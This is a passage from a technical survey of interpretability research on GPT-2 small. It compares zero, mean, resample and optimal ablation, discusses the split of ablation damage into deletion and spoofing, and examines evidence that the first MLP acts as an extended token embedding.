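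*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers searched seven models for units that respond selectively to grammatical errors, using BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each kind of error, they replaced the activations of the top 1% of units with zeros and then with their averages, and measured how much accuracy fell. In five of the models, the average activations were around 0.0001 or less, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541, the lowest of the seven. This pattern fits the formula, but the researchers ablated individual units, not whole MLP outputs, and a correlation doesn't show which method did more damage.

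Assuming a fixed direction is reasonable for "he" against "she", where every prompt compares the same two words. It doesn't hold in the task with Mary and John, because each prompt compares a different pair of names and the direction changes from prompt to prompt. If a layer always raises the right name's logit by 3 relative to the wrong one's, its contribution to the logit difference is 3 on every prompt, with zero variance. But the layer can only do this by carrying information about which name is right, so we can't treat its average contribution as a constant that carries no information. We would have to average the MLP's output vectors first, then measure $\bar m$ and $v$ along each prompt's own direction.

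### Content and substrate

*Beyond Importance* does this in a formula for comparing swaps with zero ablation. It calls the varying part of a component's output "content" and the constant part "substrate". Let $C$ be the average squared effect of the content along each prompt's direction, and $N$ the average squared effect of the substrate. The paper shows that, apart from some error terms,

$$\mathrm{ST}_{\text{swap}} \approx \frac{C}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{ST}_{\text{zero}} \approx \frac{C+N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

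where $Y$ is the intact model's logit difference and each score $\mathrm{ST}$ is the expected squared change in $Y$ divided by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. This is the linear case again, with $C$ in place of $V$ and $N$ in place of $\bar s^2$. Multiply both scores by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and they become $2C$ and $C+N$.

The paper then subtracts the zero score from the swap score, which leaves $(C-N)/2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. It takes a positive result to mean that the component mainly transports content, and a negative one to mean that the model mainly needs the component to be present. In the table above, $C-N$ is $-8$ for the MLP with an average of 3 and $+0.75$ for the one with an average of 0.5, so the two would get opposite labels even though their outputs vary by the same amount.

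Moving $\bar m$ out of the MLP into a separate bias also affects this comparison. It sets $N$ to zero, so the difference becomes positive for any component that has content. The label therefore depends on how the model is written as well as on what it computes.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that once the direction is known, the content averages to zero along it. A component that reliably favours the right answer breaks this assumption, because its content usually points the same way along the direction from the wrong answer to the right one. The error terms also depend on quantities that no one can observe in a real model.

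*Beyond Importance* tested the formula on synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions, with 10,000 pairs of 32-dimensional vectors in each configuration. The measured scores were close to the predicted ones. However, content outweighed substrate in every configuration, so the simulation did not cover the case where zeroing does more damage than swapping.

In the linear case, the swap score can be at most twice the zero score, because $N$ can't be negative. For MLP0 in GPT-2 small, the measured ratio on a test of factual recall was 2.31. The zero score was also lower than the mean score, which the linear case rules out too. Sampling error may explain some of this, but GPT-2's later layers aren't linear, so these limits need not hold.

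### When the later layers are not linear

A small departure from linearity is enough to change the order of the scores. Asiaee's paper gives a formula for the best constant to insert in place of a single neuron's output, assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic near the neuron's normal values. If $a_i$ is the neuron's output on prompt $i$, and $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the slope and curvature of the loss there, then Asiaee finds

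$$c^\star = \frac{\sum_i h_i a_i}{\sum_i h_i} - \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

When the loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, every slope $g_i$ is zero, because the predictions match at the neuron's normal output and the loss is at its minimum there. This leaves only the first fraction, an average that gives more weight to prompts where the later layers are more sensitive to the neuron. It equals the ordinary mean only if sensitivity and output are uncorrelated.

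If a neuron outputs 0 on one prompt and 4 on another, its mean output is 2, and the score for inserting $c$ is $\tfrac14\,[h_1 c^2 + h_2(c-4)^2]$.

| Sensitivity on the two prompts | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 3$ | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 (at $c = 3$) |
| $h_1 = 9$, $h_2 = 1$ | 4 | 10 | 20 | 3.6 (at $c = 0.4$) |

When the model is more sensitive on the prompt where the neuron outputs 4, zero is the worst choice. When it is much more sensitive on the prompt where the neuron outputs 0, zero does less than half as much damage as the mean. Zero ablation therefore doesn't always give a higher score than mean ablation. In both rows, neither gives a lower score than the best constant.

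### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the harm caused by information the replacement inserts, and it comes in two kinds.

- The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as if it were a different one. Suppose we insert an MLP output from the prompt about Peter and Laura into the one about Mary and John. If GPT-2 now predicts "Laura", this kind of spoofing has occurred.
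- The replacement may conflict with what is still in the stream, so that the model processes the prompt in a way that it never processed any training text. The stream might contain Mary's name from the embedding and Peter's from the borrowed output, a combination that later layers have no sensible way to handle.

Zeroing one of GPT-2's MLPs probably causes mostly the second kind, because the later layers did not learn in training to treat a missing MLP output as "no information". It could also cause the first kind if the residual stream without the MLP's output happens to resemble that of another prompt.

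Li and Janson show the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. The intact model always assigns probability 1 to the correct label. Without the component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If we replace the component's output with its output on the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and its loss is infinite. The same information is missing in both cases, so all of the extra loss comes from spoofing.

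Spoofing is different from being off-distribution. The changes that Grant and colleagues call harmless are off-distribution but involve no spoofing, while a replacement that perfectly imitates another prompt keeps the model on-distribution but gives it entirely wrong information about the actual prompt. Li and Janson also argue that "off-distribution" is too coarse a test for the inside of a network. Its parts nearly determine one another, so replacing almost any of them creates a combination that the model would never produce by itself.

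Training with dropout would make the zero score a fair measure of deletion, for the same reason as training that skips layers. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also rewards the model for spreading each computation over many redundant components. This would make the model harder to interpret. Dropout training also wouldn't improve the scores for GPT-2 itself, because retraining it would produce a different model.

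### Why the optimal score is the lowest

Li and Janson reason that if two replacements both give the model no information about the prompt, and one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to lost information. So the best measure of deletion is the damage done by the least damaging replacement. They prove that no input-independent replacement does less damage than the best constant.

Let $M(X)$ be the intact model's prediction on a random prompt $X$, and let $M_A(X,a)$ be its prediction when the researcher overwrites component $A$ with the vector $a$. The expected loss for a constant $a$ is

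$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^\star$ that makes $g$ as small as possible. Now consider any method that draws its replacement $R$ without regard to the prompt. Because $R$ and $X$ are independent, learning that $R$ equals some vector $a$ reveals nothing about $X$, so the expected loss in that case is just $g(a)$. Averaging over all the draws gives

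$$\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \;\ge\; g(a^\star)$$

since no value of $g$ is below $g(a^\star)$. All of the scores subtract the same intact loss, so they come in the same order. Zero ablation is the case where $R$ is always the zero vector, mean ablation the case where it is always $\bar m$, and resample ablation the case where it is the output on an independent prompt. The proof needs no linearity. It also makes a zero score an upper bound on the optimal score.

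The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement depends on the prompt. An output taken from the matched prompt about Alice and Kevin still carries information about the store and the apple, which the best constant can't do across a mixed set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation can therefore give a lower importance score than optimal ablation.

Even the optimal score may include some spoofing as well as deletion, because the best constant vector might still mislead the model a little. Gradient descent may also fail to find that constant, which would make the measured score too high.

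A subtler problem is that the constant is fitted to the task. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, the next word is always a name, so the best constant can preserve that information. A low optimal score shows that the component does little to distinguish these prompts from one another. The component might still be essential for recognising that a name should come next, which we could only test with a more varied set of prompts. Mean ablation has the same limitation.

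### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object task, ablating 156 components of GPT-2 small one at a time. They measured loss as KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model's predicted probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they differ more. For mean ablation, they averaged each component's output at each token position over 20,000 prompts.

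| Replacement | Average score | Optimal score as a share of this score (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal-ablation score is only 11.1% of the zero-ablation score. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for at least the other eight ninths. In the linear case, the optimal-ablation score would equal the mean-ablation score and be half the resample-ablation score. The measured ratios are about a third of those values, so the nonlinearity of the later layers matters a great deal, and switching from zero ablation to mean ablation removes only some of the excess.

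Zero ablation's average score is only 4% above that of resampling, but its ranking of components is a larger problem. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as their standard of comparison because a matched prompt causes less conflict in the residual stream. Zero-ablation scores have a rank correlation of 0.590 with counterfactual scores, against 0.825 or more for the other methods. A researcher who ranks components by zero ablation may therefore study the wrong ones. However, agreement with counterfactual ablation doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because counterfactual replacements also cause some spoofing and leave some information in place.

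These results are much weaker evidence about MLPs than about attention heads, because only 12 of the 156 components are MLPs and the rest are heads. The medians would barely change if zero ablation worked perfectly for every MLP, or if it failed much worse for MLPs than it does for heads. Li and Janson also replaced a head's output before its final matrix, which leaves the bias added after that matrix in the residual stream, but they replaced an MLP's whole output, including $b_2$. Zeroing an MLP therefore also removed a constant bias, which may make the excess larger for MLPs, but we can't tell from the 11.1% figure.

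### When researchers replace most of the model

Researchers also use ablation to replace everything except a small circuit, meaning the parts that they believe perform a task. If the model can still do the task, they conclude that the circuit is enough. Spoofing should matter more here, since many replacements can conflict with the circuit and with one another.

Li and Janson tested this on the same task by searching for good circuits under each method. When they kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They didn't include zero ablation in this comparison.

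They also looked at the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made one. Under the older methods, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. If the hand-made circuit is roughly right, spoofing from the replaced parts plausibly explains why it did so poorly under those methods.

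Zero ablation can appear to disrupt a model surprisingly little in this kind of test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a method for finding the components that produce a given prediction. Removing those components gave results that agreed to within seven percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling.

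According to the paper, many components outside the circuit lower the predicted word's logit, so zeroing them can raise that logit above its value in the intact model. In the linear case, zeroing a component changes $y$ by $-\bar s$ on average, which raises the right answer's logit if the component usually lowers it. This counts as damage in a score based on squared change or KL divergence, but as success in a score based only on whether the right word still has the highest logit. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate both the importance of a single component and how well a small circuit works alone.

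A small experiment from May 2026 shows how much the choice of replacement can change a conclusion about one component. One person studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head in that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head was driving it. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. This was one head in one model, and in the same experiment, ablating a different head reduced a second feature's activation by about 30% under both methods.

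## GPT-2's first MLP as an extended token embedding

Researchers can't infer from a high ablation score what information a component supplied. One proposal is that the first MLP in GPT-2 small (MLP0) supplies the identity of the token. On this view, when a later layer uses the fact that the word at some position is "Mary", that information comes mostly from the vector MLP0 wrote there, and much less from the row of the embedding matrix that the residual stream started with. MLP0's output is then an extended token embedding.

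The proposal is a little strange because the original embedding of a token such as "Mary" stays in the residual stream. Every later layer can still read it unless some layer cancels it. Evidence for the proposal therefore has to show that later layers rely on MLP0's version even when both are available.

### Where the idea came from

In 2022, Wang and colleagues were already reading tokens from the residual stream after the first MLP. To check whether their three name-copying heads copy names in general, they took the stream at each name just after MLP0, applied a head's weights as though the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. However, the stream contained both the embedding and MLP0's output, so the test couldn't show which of them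 the heads had used.

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for Nanda's TransformerLens library, speculates that MLP0 extends the embedding and that later layers mostly read MLP0's output when they need the input token. It describes the evidence as only suggestive and calls for a proper investigation.

The notebook's evidence comes from copying MLP outputs between prompts on the indirect object task. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in which name is repeated, such as "Mary gave the bag to" and "John gave the bag to" after the same opening clause. With the same name counted as the correct answer for both prompts in a pair, the average logit difference is 3.55 on the first and −3.55 on the second. The notebook copies one MLP's output at one position from the first run into the second. For most MLPs this barely changes the logit difference, but for MLP0 it has a large effect at the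 repeated name, the only position where the two prompts have different tokens.

The notebook understates the strength of this evidence. After the swap, the residual stream at that position contains one name's embedding and the other name's MLP0 output. If later layers identified the token mainly from the embedding, the swap should have had little effect.

The idea also came up in a forum discussion of GPT-2's embeddings. One commenter said, with medium confidence, that the first attention layer isn't used for much and that MLP0 contains most of the information about the token at each position. The commenter hadn't checked other sizes of GPT-2.

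*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found MLP0 highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggested it might act as a "further embedding". By late 2023, there was enough similar evidence that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) treated this as a known and counter-intuitive result in *Copy Suppression*. They credit it to Wang and colleagues and to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 37.

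*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later studied the same task and found a route from MLP0 to MLP10. It used transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. The MLP10 features that varied most across these prompts had strong connections, through an attention head in layer 9, to MLP0 features for two-digit numbers. So MLP10 gets information about the year from MLP0's output, although this alone doesn't show how much it also gets from the original embedding.

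### How to compute it

McDougall and colleagues define the extended embedding, which they call the effective embedding, as a function of the token and nothing else. To compute it for "Mary", a researcher takes the embedding of "Mary", skips the first attention layer, and passes the vector through the first MLP:

$$\tilde e_t = \mathrm{MLP}_0\big(\mathrm{LN}_{2,0}(e_t)\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $\mathrm{LN}_{2,0}$ is the LayerNorm before MLP0. Skipping attention excludes information about other tokens. The calculation also omits the position vector, so "Mary" has the same extended embedding at the start and end of a prompt.

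Doing this for all roughly 50,000 tokens gives a table with the same shape as the embedding matrix, with one row of 768 numbers per token. A researcher studying how a late attention head processes each token can use this table in place of the embedding matrix, without running the model on any text.

### Deleting the original embedding

The main experiment tests whether the layers after the first block need the original embedding at all. After that block, the stream at position $i$ is

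$$x_1 = e_t + p_i + \mathrm{attn}_0 + \mathrm{mlp}_0$$

where $p_i$ is the position vector and the last two terms are the outputs of the first attention layer and MLP0. McDougall and colleagues subtracted $e_t$ at this point. Attention and MLP0 in the first block had already used the embedding normally, so their outputs didn't change. Every later layer, and the final step that produces the logits, then worked without it.

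They ran this on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and averaged the loss over the first 1,024 positions of each. The loss was 3.047 for the intact model and 3.044 without the original embedding. McDougall and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with first finding this effect.

The improvement makes the correct token only about 0.3% more probable, which is too small a change for its direction to mean much. The lack of a rise in loss is more striking, because GPT-2 can't predict text well without information about which words are in its input. If the later layers had got this information mainly from the original embedding, they would have had little left to work with beyond what the first attention layer had gathered, and the loss should have risen sharply. So the token's identity must survive in the other three terms.

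The position vector can't carry information about the token, because it is the same whichever token is at that position. The attention output or MLP0's output could carry it, and the deletion experiment doesn't show which does. An attention head can attend to its own position and copy the current token forward, and Wang and colleagues found a head in the first layer that attends strongly to the current token. The evidence for MLP0 over attention therefore comes from the swap in Nanda's notebook, the heavy damage from ablating MLP0, and the tests on individual heads described below.

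Deleting the embedding is itself a zero ablation, which risks taking the model off-distribution. That risk strengthens the result, because going off-distribution would normally add damage. If the deletion still causes no measurable damage, the later layers probably didn't need what the researchers deleted. However, average loss can stay level while some predictions improve and others get worse, so comparing the original and ablated models' predictions token by token would be a stricter test.

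Deleting the embedding shows that MLP0's output, together with whatever the first attention layer adds, is enough for later layers. Those layers might still normally read both the embedding and MLP0's output, and manage with either. Showing that they rely more on MLP0's output requires cases where the two conflict, as in Nanda's swap, or a breakdown of what a particular head reads.

### What individual heads read

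McDougall and colleagues made such a breakdown for head 7 in layer 10, which mainly stops the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

One part of an attention head's weights determines where the head attends, by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. Another part determines what the head writes once it attends there. McDougall and colleagues tested both parts, using the extended embedding to represent the earlier token.

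For the writing part, they computed how the head changes every logit when it attends to a given token:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \tilde e_t$$

$W_{OV}$ is the head's writing matrix and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. On real text, when the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, the figure was 78.24%. The table of extended embeddings therefore predicts the head's behaviour on real prompts fairly well.

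For the attention part, they used a token's output vector as the query, to represent "the model is about to predict this word", and the extended embeddings of all tokens as keys. The best-matching key was the same token's extended embedding in 95.72% of cases.

The head responds to an output vector on one side and an extended embedding on the other, and the two are not interchangeable. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so the head might simply match similar vectors. When they put the extended embedding on both sides, the match became much weaker. Heads that detect repeated words, such as head 0 in layer 3, instead match much better with extended embeddings on both sides. This makes sense, because they compare a word in the prompt with an earlier word in the prompt.

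On the indirect object task, McDougall and colleagues also split the head's preference for one name over the other by the component that supplied each part of the query and key. MLP0 made the largest contribution on the key side. This is the most direct evidence for the proposal because the head could read from the whole residual stream, including the original embedding, but it covers only one head on one task.

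McDougall and colleagues conclude that the extended embedding doesn't faithfully capture this head's attention. They took the 5% of predictions where the head helped most and, in each, picked the two earlier tokens it attended to most. At those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's key input that points along the extended embedding. The median change in attention was −0.09, and for a quarter of the tokens attention fell by 0.19 or more. These losses are large, since average attention to these tokens had been only 0.21.

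They also ran the model with every attention head restricted to the current token and the special marker at the start of the text, and recorded the residual stream just before layer 10. This vector also depends only on the token and its position, but it includes everything the first ten blocks do with that token. The median change with this vector was −0.06, so later blocks add some token information that MLP0's output lacks, and part of what the head uses comes from context.

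Both figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers chose tokens with unusually high attention, and almost any disturbance will lower a value chosen for being high. A comparison with a random disturbance of the same size would show how much of the −0.09 comes from this selection.

### What the first attention layer adds

On a real prompt, MLP0 also takes in the position vector and the first attention layer's output, so its output can differ from the extended embedding and between two occurrences of the same word.

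In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the extended embedding of "Mary" is the same both times, but MLP0's input differs. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the first attention layer that attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence, so at the second "Mary", MLP0 can receive a signal that the name is a repeat. Ablating MLP0 on this task may remove that signal as well as the name.

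Words that span several tokens cause the same difficulty. GPT-2 splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space precedes it. The extended embedding of "keley" depends only on that fragment, but in a real run the first attention layer can bring in information from "Ber" before MLP0 acts. The early stage at which a model joins fragments into larger units is called detokenization, and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) studies GPT-2's first attention layer for its role in this stage.

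These findings count against the guess in Nanda's notebook that the first attention layer doesn't do much. It's safer to say that MLP0's output is mostly about the current token, with some local context mixed in. To measure how much, a researcher could record MLP0's output at many occurrences of each token and split its variance into a part that depends on the token and a part that differs between occurrences of the same token. If the second part were small, the extended embedding would be a good stand-in for the layer's real output.

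### The shared matrix as a possible cause

Nanda guesses in a notebook that MLP0 took on this role because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. This explanation has two versions, and the evidence for each is different.

The original token embedding stays in the residual stream until the end, where GPT-2 multiplies the stream by the token embedding matrix to get logits. Ignoring LayerNorm, the embedding of the current token $t$ adds $e_s\cdot e_t$ to the logit of each token $s$. This is usually largest when $s = t$, so the embedding pushes the model to predict the current token again.

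Suppose every embedding has length 3, and those of "to" and "John" have a cosine of 0.3. After "gave the apple to", the embedding of "to" contributes 9 to the logit of a second "to" and 2.7 to that of "John". If the final LayerNorm scales these down to a fifth, the gap is 1.26, which multiplies the probability of "to" relative to "John" by about 3.5. The rest of the model has to overcome this. The contributions are also symmetric between tokens, since $e_s\cdot e_t = e_t\cdot e_s$, which is Nanda's objection to using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. MLP0 can help with both problems by writing the token's identity in directions that don't raise its own logit, or by cancelling part of the embedding.

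McDougall and colleagues discuss the copying push as one of three speculative reasons why heads that suppress repetition form, not as an explanation of MLP0. They note that weaker versions of these heads also appear in Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices, and that this counts against the idea. They suggest checking whether tokens usually attend to themselves in these heads early in the training of a model with a shared matrix. If so, the heads may have formed to cancel the push.

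The deletion experiment can't settle whether the model learned to cancel the embedding's push toward predicting the current token again. Removing the embedding removes that push, and the loss did fall slightly. But if the model had learned to cancel the push, removing it would only make the model assign too little probability to immediate repeats. Words seldom follow themselves, so the loss would barely change either way.

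In the other version, the shared matrix has to meet conflicting demands. An output vector has to reflect which contexts a token follows, and an input vector what the token implies about the words after it. "A" and "an" appear after much the same words, so their output vectors can be similar, but their input vectors need to be clearly different because "an" rules out most of the nouns that can follow "a". If training shapes the matrix mainly for output, the first layers have to turn output vectors into useful inputs, and MLP0 is well placed to do that.

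Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that training shapes the matrix this way. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices, then measured the cosine between each token's two vectors and averaged over tokens. The shared matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the other version's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The same comparison between GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has a shared matrix, and Pythia-2.8B, which has separate ones, gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

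They also trained a shared-matrix OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded where the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, came from. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the matrix came from its output role. When they multiplied the input gradients by five, the matrix moved slightly towards its input role. After 10,000 steps, its cosine with the separate input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its cosine with the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These are single training runs, so a shift of 0.006 is weak evidence, although other scaling factors showed the same trend.

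None of these experiments involved GPT-2 or measured what the first MLP does, but one result bears on it indirectly. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map from each layer's stream to the model's final predictions and measured the remaining error. At the input, the error was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 with separate ones. If the first MLP repaired the whole mismatch, we might expect this gap to close after the first block. Instead, it persisted through the early layers and narrowed gradually. This is weak evidence that the repair takes more than one layer, because the error measures how well the stream predicts the next word, not how well it identifies the current one.

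A direct test would compare pairs of models that differ only in whether the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, deleting the original embedding after the first block in both. If sharing is the cause, the deletion should harm only the model with separate matrices. The two OLMo-1B models allow a first test without any training, though they learned from different versions of the data. A convincing answer would need several pairs trained on identical data. Repeating the test on checkpoints from throughout training would show whether later layers stop relying on the embedding as the shared matrix becomes more like an unembedding.

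If GPT-2's first MLP acts as an extended embedding because the model shares one matrix between embedding and unembedding, then among newer models the effect should appear mostly in small ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among models that share the matrix, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't.

### Other sizes of GPT-2, and Pythia

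McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, again using the extended embedding as the key. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most strongly opposed the right answer on the indirect object task. This suggests that the extended embedding is also meaningful in this larger model, but it doesn't show that later layers would work without the original embedding.

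Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, provides another kind of evidence by replacing MLPs with linear maps. For each layer, Balogh collected the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the linear map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. The map includes a constant, so it preserves the layer's average output as well as the linear part of its variation. This is a much gentler intervention than zero-ablation. Balogh measured the resulting change in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss.

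| Model | Width of the stream | Shares one matrix | Perplexity cost of a linear first MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | yes | +1.77% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | no | +16.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | no | +9.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | no | +27.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | no | +513.2% |

In GPT-2 Large, the replacement raises perplexity by no more than 3.7% in any layer, and by much less in the first. In Pythia-2.8B, the same replacement in layer 0 multiplies perplexity by about six.

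This experiment tests whether the first MLP needs its nonlinearity, so it doesn't show that the MLP is unimportant in GPT-2 Large and vital in Pythia-2.8B. A linear map can carry a token's identity, for instance by copying the embedding into different directions. The 1.77% is therefore compatible with an extended embedding that is close to a linear function of the original one. That would also fit the copying explanation, since a linear map can move the identity out of the directions that the output step reads.

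Balogh's introduction calls the first layer of GPT-2 Medium "catastrophic" to replace and states that the pattern repeats across model sizes. The paper's tables don't support either claim. For GPT-2 Medium, they list only layers 1 to 23, described as "all non-embedding", and give no figure for layer 0. Balogh did test layer 0 in GPT-2 Large, and the result was not catastrophic. The tables don't include GPT-2 small, the model the proposal is about.

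Unlike GPT-2's, Pythia's first MLP depends on the token alone. Attention and MLP in each Pythia block read the same input in parallel, so the first MLP never receives the first attention layer's output. Pythia also handles position inside attention instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. The first MLP therefore gives exactly the same output every time "Mary" occurs, and the extended embedding is an exact description of what MLP0 writes. This does not show whether later layers rely on it.

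Some of the 513% may reflect a poor fit rather than a strongly nonlinear layer. Ten thousand tokens of Wikipedia text probably contain only a few thousand different ones, and because the input to Pythia-2.8B's first MLP depends on the token alone, the linear map was fitted to only that many distinct examples. The map has 2,560 input dimensions, and with so few examples per dimension, it can match the tokens it was fitted to almost perfectly and be badly wrong on others. GPT-2 Large avoids this problem because position and attention make nearly every input different. Fitting the map on every token in Pythia's vocabulary would be an easy check and would require no text.

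Even a corrected figure would be weak evidence about the effect of sharing the matrix, because Pythia and GPT-2 also differ in how they handle position and in whether attention comes before the MLP. Balogh attributes the gap between the families mainly to this last difference.

The extended embedding also complicates Balogh's results for later layers. Balogh trained small classifiers to predict when an MLP in GPT-2 Medium needs its nonlinearity, giving them either the original embedding or everything else in the stream, which the paper calls context. Context alone did about as well as the full stream, and Balogh concludes that token identity adds nothing. But context includes MLP0's output. If MLP0 writes an extended embedding in GPT-2 Medium too, subtracting the original embedding leaves the token's identity in the context. The conclusion may still be right, since Balogh has separate evidence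 for it, including lists of tokens that failed to carry over from one body of text to another. But removing the token's identity from the stream in GPT-2 would require subtracting the extended embedding as well.

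## What breaks when the first MLP is removed, and why

Deleting the original token embedding after GPT-2 small's first block barely changed the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. If the later layers instead get each token's identity from MLP0's output, removing that output should damage almost any task that depends on which words the prompt contains, whatever the researcher replaces it with. Published measurements mostly match these predictions, but they use different replacements at different token positions, so similar results can have different causes.

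### Replacing the output with an average

Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 small's MLPs one at a time on the indirect object task. Knocking out MLP0 reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the name that occurs twice. Knocking out any one of the other 11 had little effect, but knocking out all 11 together had about the same effect as knocking out MLP0 alone. The joint knockout gave a logit difference of −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as probable as the right one.

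These knockouts were mean ablations, so the damage can't be an artifact of zeros. Wang and colleagues apparently replaced the output at every token position with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", MLP0's output at each name becomes an average over a list of 100 first names. The outputs at "store" and "apple" become averages too, because the place and the object came from a list of common words. The other nine tokens, such as "went" and the final "to", are the same in every sentence of the template, so averaging preserves the information about which token is there.

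MLP0's output therefore loses the identity of only five of the 14 tokens. The original embeddings of all 14, including "Mary" and "John", stay in the residual stream. If the later layers could easily use those embeddings instead, the model should still have predicted the right answer.

The reversal also shows that MLP0's output isn't the only source of token identity. Wang and colleagues drew the right and wrong names at random from the same list. If the ablation had removed all information about which names the prompt contains, the average logit difference would have been zero. It was negative, so some of this information still reached the output, either from the original embeddings or from the first attention layer, and the later layers processed it in a way that favored the wrong name.

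It's unclear why they favoured the repeated name. They may have been copying names crudely, since a head that spread its attention evenly over the three name tokens would give two thirds of it to the repeated name. They may also have lost the signal that normally suppresses the repeated name. But when Wang and colleagues removed the four heads that carry this signal from their hand-made circuit, the logit difference only fell to 0.24, which is close to zero but still positive.

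The averages also erase any sign that the second "Mary" is a repeat, which may cause some of the damage. The average itself may cause some too, since no single name produces that vector. Li and Janson's results on the same task make this second cause plausible, because the median component's optimal-ablation score was only a third of its mean-ablation score.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* also used averages. In one of its prompts, four people are "born in" 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the text ends with "Elizabeth born in", so the next token should be "6". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the next member of the sequence and the last one given, here "6" minus "5". They replaced each MLP's output, again apparently at every position, with its average over prompts in which randomly chosen members replaced the sequence. This average still reflects that a position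 holds a number, but not which number.

| MLP removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | −62.6% | −96.0% | −84.8% |
| MLP9 | −71.3% | −84.1% | −84.0% |
| Each of the other ten | −2.7% to −32.7% | −18.2% to −49.2% | +6.4% to −41.3% |

On number words, removing MLP0 leaves almost no preference for the next member over the last. We'd expect this if the later layers could no longer identify the numbers in the prompt. On numerals, more than a third of the preference survives, so some information must reach the output without going through MLP0.

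MLP0 and MLP9 have similar ablation scores but seem to do very different things. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after each block. In the example above, the top token is "5" after MLP8 and "6" after MLP9. The same switch from the last member to the next occurred in 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts. After MLP0, the top token is "order", which is unrelated to the sequence. MLP9 appears to help compute the next member, while MLP0 supplies something that this computation needs.

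Removing another part of the first block can also do this much damage. Removing one head of the first attention layer reduced the preference by 91.9% on number words, but by only 4.6% on numerals. MLP0 receives this head's output, so removing MLP0 may also remove whatever MLP0 computed from that output.

### Deleting the whole first block

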